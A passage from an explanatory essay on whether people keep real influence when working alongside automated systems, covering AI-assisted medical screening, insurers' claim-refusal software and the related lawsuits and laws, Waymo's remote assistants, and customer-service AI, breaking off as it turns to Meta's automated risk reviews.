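Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, even very experienced readers gave the right rating less than half the time. A hospital that looked only at its readers' usual results would therefore have trouble telling which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

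The figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, the readers knew that no patient was waiting, and a rating can be one category off without changing whether a woman is recalled. The study also compared readers' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would do better without AI. MASAI is reassuring on that point, because the AI group did not have more interval cancers. But its readers were mostly experienced, and they examined the scans themselves before turning on the AI's marks.

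### Colonoscopy without the AI

Automation bias affects decisions made with the AI present, whereas *skill loss* would show up when it is absent, as with the pilots who navigated badly without their computer. The best-known medical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI highlights possible growths. Colonoscopy and breast screening are also where AI has the strongest evidence of benefit, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

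*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The study compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

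Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is weaker evidence of skill loss than it first appears, because the study had no comparison centres without AI and so can't rule out other changes over those months. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Unless the tool made doctors worse while they were using it, something else had probably changed as well, such as the workload or the patients.

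Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively when it was absent. That habit could be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but patients would be worse off in the meantime either way. A better test would introduce the tool at randomly chosen centres and track how the same doctors perform without AI over time, both at those centres and at the others.

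### Finding out who was right

Screening programmes can often learn later whether a scan was read correctly, which most automated workflows cannot do. In MASAI, pathologists examined tissue from women with suspected cancer, and Sweden's health records showed which cancers screening had missed. A shop that refuses an honest customer may never find out, and a doctor who signs an insurance denial may never hear what happened to the patient. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, let a programme compare different ways of combining radiologists and AI by their results, without having to decide which was more convincing on a particular scan.

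Later diagnoses don't fully show whether a scan was read correctly. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening scans of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 of the women's scans (31%) and none in the other 82, so most of these cancers were not clear reading errors. The opposite error, finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm, can go permanently undetected because nobody can tell after treatment what the cancer would have done.

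Comparing interval cancers is slow and requires many women. The MASAI researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 participants, far more than one hospital could follow in a reasonable time. They published the comparison in January 2026, more than four years after the first woman joined, and it applies to the version of the AI they had used since 2021.

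## Health insurance claims: a person required to sign

Laws in many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. These laws require a person's involvement, but they have much less effect on what the doctor sees, how long they have to review the claim, or whether they ever disagree with the software.

### How a request reaches a doctor

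An insurer may decide whether to cover a treatment before or after the patient receives it. Under *prior authorisation*, a doctor or hospital asks for approval before treatment, so a wrong refusal can stop the care. A *claim* comes after treatment, so a wrong refusal leaves someone with a bill.

In both cases the insurer records the request, checks the patient's plan, compares the treatment with its coverage policy, and approves or refuses. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, under many plans, to an independent reviewer. According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the comparison is traditionally done by a nurse, who screens the claim, and then a *medical director* (a doctor on the insurer's staff), who reviews it. Refusing a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so the insurer Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them.

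Software now does much of the recording and comparing, and it can approve some requests without a person, but refusals on medical grounds still go to a clinician. The difference is justified because a wrong refusal hurts the patient, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. In 2024, insurers made nearly 53 million prior-authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage alone, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65.

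### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a Cigna system. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would accept each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and, if they don't match, marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director. Former employees told the reporters that directors signed these refusals in batches without opening any patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 claims.

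Internal records showed that Cigna's medical directors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director refused 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. Every month, Cigna sent its directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

In this workflow, automation created the human step. Cigna had been paying for some of these tests every time without anyone reviewing the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million a year, or $135 per refusal. Once software had made refusing claims easy, Cigna needed doctors to sign refusals that it would not have issued before. The most consequential decision was whether to put the test on the list, and Cigna's managers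 made it once for all 17,800 claims.

A list can also be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

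### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

Adults read non-fiction silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second.

| Time per claim | Words a doctor could read | Doctors' hours for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 claims in 10 seconds) | Less than 1 | 17 |
| 1.2 seconds | 5 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 240 | 5,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 25,000 |

Software already compares codes reliably. Five words might cover the name of a test and a diagnosis, and a doctor who has seen the same mismatch many times may be able to confirm it at a glance, without rereading the coverage policy. The doctor could add a reason why this patient needed the test anyway, but that reason would be in the medical record.

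Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of refusals supports much the same conclusion. If the director with 121,000 refusals worked 40 eight-hour days in those two months and did nothing else, they had at most 9.5 seconds per claim, enough to read 38 words. This estimate depends on the count being right. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total refusals, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

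Reading time was probably not the main expense. If an hour of a doctor's time costs $150, a one-minute review costs $2.50, a small part of the $135 Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test. But claims arrive with codes rather than medical notes, so someone would have to obtain the notes before a doctor could read them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would also mean hiring many more medical directors. Reviewing 300,000 claims at a minute each would occupy about 16 doctors full time for two months.

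### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that because reviews happen after treatment, nobody loses care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that summarises both sides' positions, its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argue that directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

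The patients suing Cigna allege that this was rubber-stamping. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd found that they had not adequately supported their claim for unpaid benefits, but he let other parts of the suit continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to members under the federal law on employee benefits, and that it broke California's unfair competition law by letting software make decisions that the state reserves for licensed clinicians.

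No court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected. The last written argument on that question would be due in March 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict, a forecasting tool, is harder to assess because the two sides disagree about what its forecasts were for. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay.

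UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the workflow. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, collect records from the facilities. They can approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a patient, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Coordinators use nH Predict to help families plan for discharge and to help choose the next review date. UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse care, that the doctors don't rely on the tool, and that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation in May 2023.

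Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They also say it has a 90% error rate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Their complaint bases that figure on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. This is a poor measure of error because patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast has some influence. A doctor can end a patient's cover only when the case comes up for review, and a coordinator may schedule that review earlier if the tool predicts 15 days than if it predicts 25. The doctor would then decide sooner whether to end cover for a patient who heals slowly, though the doctor may still decide properly.

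A 2024 Senate staff investigation found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict, but this is weak evidence that the tool caused it. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the investigation had also documented ways in which insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations. They also reported that in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for that kind of care, and the court accepted this on the evidence before it.

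In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the suit but kept two contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth honoured its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents about the tool's design, the evaluation and pay of its staff, and its internal AI Review Board. The court postponed the central question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. In September it let UnitedHealth revise its answer and extended the patients' deadline for naming experts to 14 October, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class.

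### What appeals reveal

Appeals give the best available evidence of what happens when a person looks again at a refusal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it examined refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Among appealed refusals that naviHealth had issued, they reversed 97%.

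Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 180 and won 171, so at least 17% of refusals would be reversed if patients appealed them all. The share would be 95% if the other 820 were just like the appealed ones, but they were probably better justified on average. For a 2022 report, the inspector general had clinicians re-examine a sample of refused prior authorisations for all kinds of care, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Reversal rates also differ by type of care. The American Hospital Association reports 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

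A reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, since an appeal may include documents that the original request lacked. The 2024 figures are also of little use for judging nH Predict, because they concern prior authorisation, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for that a year earlier. If that is true, naviHealth's clinicians were working without the tool when they issued refusals that were usually overturned when appealed.

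By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals before issuing them, or to identify the patients least likely to appeal.

### What the law requires beyond a signature

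Legislators and regulators have responded with rules that describe the human step in more detail.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires besides a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Real human influence on the decision. Without it, the decision is lawful only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result |
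| California's SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | A clinician competent in the medical question, who considers the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | 1 January 2026 | An appropriately licensed clinician for every refusal, and no fee for the contractor if the patient wins on appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for many high-risk uses | A system whose overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it |

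SB 1120 comes closest to addressing the alleged faults of PxDx. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and software that helps with reviews may not rely only on data about groups of patients. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so arguing that a system is not an algorithm would help an insurer little. State regulators can inspect the tools. But federal law exempts many employers' self-funded health plans from the statute, and Medicare Advantage follows federal rules.

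How Article 22 applies depends on whether the person had real influence over the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a forecast like nH Predict's could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always followed it, even with a doctor's name on the letter. The loss of a nursing place is surely significant enough for the rule to apply, but an insurer's refusal to pay for a blood test may not be.

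Article 14 has the fullest account of what an overseer needs, and it covers much of the four conditions for leverage. Employers must also assign the work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as well as decisions on public benefits, including healthcare, but a private insurer's software for checking claims is not obviously on it.

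**WISeR** is a pilot that extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely used it. It runs in six states until the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Technology companies review requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. CMS says it can withhold payment from a company, or remove the company from the pilot, for inaccurate decisions.

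Losing the fee after a successful appeal is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. If 18% of refusals were appealed and 95% of those were reversed, as with nursing facilities, a company would keep 83% of its fees on refusals even if every refusal were wrong. Appeals under WISeR could be rarer still. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor whose request is refused can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, and so risks that nobody will pay for it.

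The early results are hard to interpret. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted services fell by about 20%, while untargeted services hardly changed. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes the same study. Patients may have received less wasteful care, less of the care they needed, or both. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and a clinician who reviews refusals can't help patients whose doctors never sent a request. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's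 AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government.

None of these four rules sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload, so a clinician could meet the formal qualifications and still have only seconds to decide.

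### Whether the required person makes things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules like these can do harm. It compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. People often can't judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they override good advice as well as bad. A rule that relies on their judgment therefore gives little protection. It also makes a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the human check instead of asking whether anyone should use the system at all.

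PxDx fits this argument well if the former employees' account is accurate. A letter with a doctor's signature and the words "not medically necessary" looks like a clinical judgement. A patient who knew that software had compared two codes might be more likely to appeal. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it, before the public or its representatives approve it. An insurer could produce such evidence by adding some wrongly flagged claims to a director's queue and counting how many the director catches.

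The signature also affects who takes the blame. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest person absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447. At Cigna, a medical director's name goes on the letter, although others chose the list and tracked the director's speed. The comparison is imperfect because both lawsuits are against the companies, not their doctors. Medical directors also have professional duties, and unlike the pilots, they could stop to open a file without risking a crash.

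People who defend requiring a human signature can point to those same lawsuits, because the requirement gave patients something to enforce when they could not sue over the software's accuracy. The Minnesota judge dismissed claims that would have made the court assess whether refusals were medically reasonable, because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claim is that UnitedHealth promised a human decision and did not provide one. The patients in California rely on a law that reserves these decisions for clinicians.

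The reversals are further evidence for keeping people in the process, since a person who reviews a nursing-facility refusal again usually reverses it. But the patient has to ask for that second review, often while ill.

Requiring a doctor's review can also usefully slow refusals down, because an insurer can issue only as many as its doctors have time to review. When doctors spend only 1.2 seconds on each one, there is almost no limit. With prior authorisation, waiting for a review may instead delay the patient's treatment.

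On this evidence, the law requires a person to sign refusals but does not ensure that they have real influence over the decision. The evidence for this is strongest for PxDx, where the number of refusals alone leaves reviewers little time for judgement. For nH Predict, the question remains open until a court hears the evidence. Insurers keep most of the influence by writing coverage lists and setting workloads, though patients regain some by appealing. A regulator could check human review directly by adapting the inspector general's 2022 method so that independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of only those refusals that nobody appealed. For nursing facilities, about 400 cases would be enough to estimate the share of these refusals that were wrong to within five percentage points.

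## Driverless taxis and customer service: people kept for exceptions

Robotaxi companies and customer service departments mostly bring in a person only for exceptions, whereas many insurers need a doctor to sign every medical refusal, even routine ones. Software often selects the exceptions. A person's influence on the outcome then depends on what they are asked and on whether anyone is free to answer.

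### What a remote assistant does

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It automated ordinary driving first. Waymo reports that over the first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a *remote assistant*, an employee or contractor at a screen who may be thousands of miles away.

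Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes the job of the assistants who answer requests from its cars. Some requests are for a simple check, such as whether the car is empty or clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. The assistant usually replies within seconds and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. The car keeps control of its driving, and its software can reject the advice. In one case, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

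Assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate, so they can't take over as a pilot can. Because they don't watch the cars between requests, they also can't catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected. The tool that comes closest to driving lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

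Waymo gives wider responsibilities to a senior group, the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police, passengers and tow trucks. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### Who the assistants are

About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, though some will be parked or charging. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team is entirely in the United States.

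Assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. All assistants must pass a test for each type of request they handle and retrain every six months. Waymo measures how often they are right as well as how fast they work, whereas the scorecards that Cigna sent its doctors tracked speed. An assistant who makes a mistake must have more training before handling live requests again.

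Senator Edward J. Markey put the same questions to seven companies. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that only Waymo used assistants based abroad. Its objections are that a foreign licence doesn't prove knowledge of American road rules, and that a signal takes longer to reach the Philippines (typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 within the US). The objection about licences seems stronger, because an extra tenth of a second each way matters little if the car brakes for itself and can wait for the answer.

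All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would be misleading, because the software resolves the vast majority before a person answers. But without figures, outsiders can't tell how much the cars rely on people.

### A wrong answer

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

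The car was acting correctly until a person's answer made it do the wrong thing. Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing when an assistant suggests a path, because the car can use its sensors to check whether something is in the way. It is less convincing for the question about the bus, because software that could recognise a wrong answer would probably not have needed a person's help.

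The assistant was in Michigan, so staffing from abroad doesn't explain the error. One incident also can't show how often assistants get things wrong.

Other mistakes may never reach an assistant. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, for example, the closure won't trigger a request for help. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway service nationwide and then recalled its cars to change how they handle closed lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

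### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they first send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

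According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm their requests for help rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Several accounts mistakenly reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

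In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks had to fetch 62 cars, and police or firefighters moved two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

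Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have needed to free them in a particular order. An assistant who handles one car's question at a time would struggle to work out that order.

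### Why staffing for the average fails

A company can staff for average demand if its exceptions are unrelated to one another. Suppose 100 taxis share two assistants. Each taxi asks for help about once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the two assistants together have about 50 minutes of work per hour. Some hours will have 110 or 120 requests by chance, but the assistants could answer 240.

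Then the traffic lights fail, and each taxi needs an answer from an assistant after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only four taxis a minute. After ten minutes about 70 of the 100 taxis are stopped, and before long about 80 are, each waiting roughly 20 minutes for a 30-second answer. Keeping nearly all of them moving would take ten assistants or more, at least five times as many as usual, for an emergency that might last a few hours a year.

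As a fleet grows, it becomes easier to overlook the risk that many cars will need help at once. Unrelated requests even out across thousands of cars, so a large company can manage with fewer assistants per car on an ordinary day. But a power cut affects all the cars in an area at the same time, whatever the size of the fleet.

The company could also take cars off the road. If it parks 80 of the 100 taxis as soon as the lights fail, two assistants can just about keep up with the remaining 20. No more taxis are moving than in the jam, but the parked ones are not blocking junctions. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says that if a lorry's request gets no reply, it will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Such a manoeuvre may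 be difficult in a city whose streets are already full.

Waymo chose mainly to have its cars send fewer requests. It can now mark an area as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark traffic lights. An alert also warns staff when these requests surge. Waymo told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added.

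These measures deal with one shared cause, and the next failure may have a different one. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that fireworks and heavy traffic disrupted Waymo's cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that many ran out of battery in the traffic jams and made them worse. A California law that applies from July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. The insurance rules set no such numerical limit for the human step.

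### Klarna, Lunar and L'Oréal

In customer service, the routine cases are questions such as where a parcel is or when a payment is due. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

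In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Its AI assistant still handled most cases, although many reports called the hiring a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

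Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers"), concludes that Klarna needed experts for complicated cases. The title misreads the 2024 figure, which was Klarna's estimate of how much work the assistant did, not a count of dismissals.

Lunar, a Danish online bank, reports a similar division of work. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says that 80% of customer sessions end without going to a person, and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything (Andersen, 2026, *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). The comparison is biased in the AI's favor, because people used to answer the hard questions as well as the easy ones. Some of the 80% may also be sessions in which the customer gave up.

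Exceptions can arrive together in customer service too. Suppose a bank normally has 1,000 chats a day and its AI settles 800, leaving 200 for staff. One morning a batch of payments fails. Customers start 2,000 chats, and the AI can settle only 60% of them because it can't explain what went wrong. Staff get the other 800, four times their usual number. They can take longer to respond than Waymo's assistants, since a waiting customer doesn't block an ambulance as a stopped taxi can, but someone whose rent payment has failed can't wait long.

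### How much the remaining staff can decide

The usual measures of these systems are the share of chats they handle, their speed and customer satisfaction, none of which shows what staff are allowed to do. A human agent who takes over a complicated case might be able to refund any amount, or might only be able to repeat the policy the AI already quoted.

Advisers at L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The 64% is the fall in the time it takes to handle a case. Software has taken over the clicking, and the adviser apparently still decides who gets a code. This is like the refund shop that automated its forms and bank transfers but left the clerk to decide. The size of the discounts advisers can give, and whether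 they can depart from the policy in other ways, would be better evidence of their leverage than the 64%.

Being an exception therefore says little about how much a person can decide:

| Exception | What the person can decide | If the answer is late |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic light | Whether the car may go | The car may block a junction |
| School bus | Yes or no | The car keeps waiting, which is correct |
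| Collision | Whom to call and where to send the car | An injured person may wait for help |
| Discount at L'Oréal | Whether to issue a code | The customer waits |

Waymo's ordinary assistants have little discretion, but their answers can determine what a car does. In one case, an assistant's one-word answer sent a car past a school bus. The software had chosen the question, and the assistant couldn't watch for other dangers or take over the driving if the answer was wrong. The Event Response Team, by contrast, handles open-ended problems and has several ways to act.

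Customer service agents may have more discretion than Waymo assistants but less at stake in each case. They also have time to ask the customer questions, while Waymo assistants, who answer within seconds, mostly don't. The agents' influence depends on which customers reach them. Like the refund clerk, they can't help customers who give up after the AI turns them down.

Neither remote assistants nor customer service agents automatically have a say in the rules. Waymo's managers decided that cars should request help at traffic lights without power, and how many assistants should be on duty. Those two decisions affected what happened on the evening of the power cut more than any single answer from an assistant did. A customer service agent who sees the same unfair refusal 50 times could help correct the policy, but only if someone asks for the agent's view.

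### Whether answered exceptions become training data

If workers train their replacements, as in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, each exception a person handles should help shrink the human share of the work.

The companies' accounts partly support this. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and says improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile. Aurora records its assistants' sessions and reviews them to improve its product. Neither says it trains its driving software directly on assistants' answers. Engineers could get the same result by noticing which questions keep coming up and writing a fix, which is closer to what Waymo describes after the power cut. The companies keep their request rates secret, so outsiders can't check how fast they are falling.

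Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either, because their staffing figures don't cover the same jobs. Guillaud recalls that Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, had 1.5 support workers for every car, while Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Waymo also employs many people to clean, charge and repair its cars.

The evidence is even weaker for customer service. Lunar, a bank, doesn't train its own models, so it can't reduce the share of cases people handle by training a model on its staff's answers. Those answers could still help Lunar write better instructions for the AI, and a supplier's new model could take over more cases without being trained on them.

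Assistants can have more work even as the rate of requests falls, if Waymo's cars drive many more miles. Their answers are useful as training data only if they are right. If an assistant wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a school bus had its lights flashing, that answer would teach the software to drive past the next such bus, unless someone checked the recording first.

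## Corporate risk review: automating the ethical check

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, started automating most of its product reviews in 2025. These reviews cover both legal compliance and ethical questions, such as whether a new feature could harm children. People often expect organisations to automate ethical review last, because it involves judging whether a product could hurt someone.

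### Meta's reviewers and the FTC

Before the change, people did almost all of this work. They looked for threats to users' privacy and for what Meta calls integrity risks, such as violent content and falsehoods. A product team couldn't release an update until the reviewers approved it. According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, the company put an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month through privacy review. Reviewers could ask for changes, but if a product team disagreed, the decision went up to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive.

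Meta was legally required to have some form of privacy review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put the company under a privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 the US government alleged that Meta had broken it. The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, the 2020 order requires it to assess the risks to users' information and the safeguards against them, and to record whether it approved the product, rejected it or set conditions. For riskier products, including any aimed at minors, Meta must write a report that also lists the safeguards it decided against and explains why.

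The order doesn't say that a person must do the review, whereas many state laws require a doctor to review a medical refusal. It does require people further from the individual product, including compliance officers, a committee of independent directors and an outside assessor who examines the privacy programme every two years. Meta can't remove its chief privacy officer for product without a majority vote of that committee, but the order gives ordinary reviewers no such protection. The order also covers only privacy, so it doesn't require Meta to review products for social harm. Where it mentions "integrity", it means protecting data from corruption.

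### What changed in 2025 and 2026

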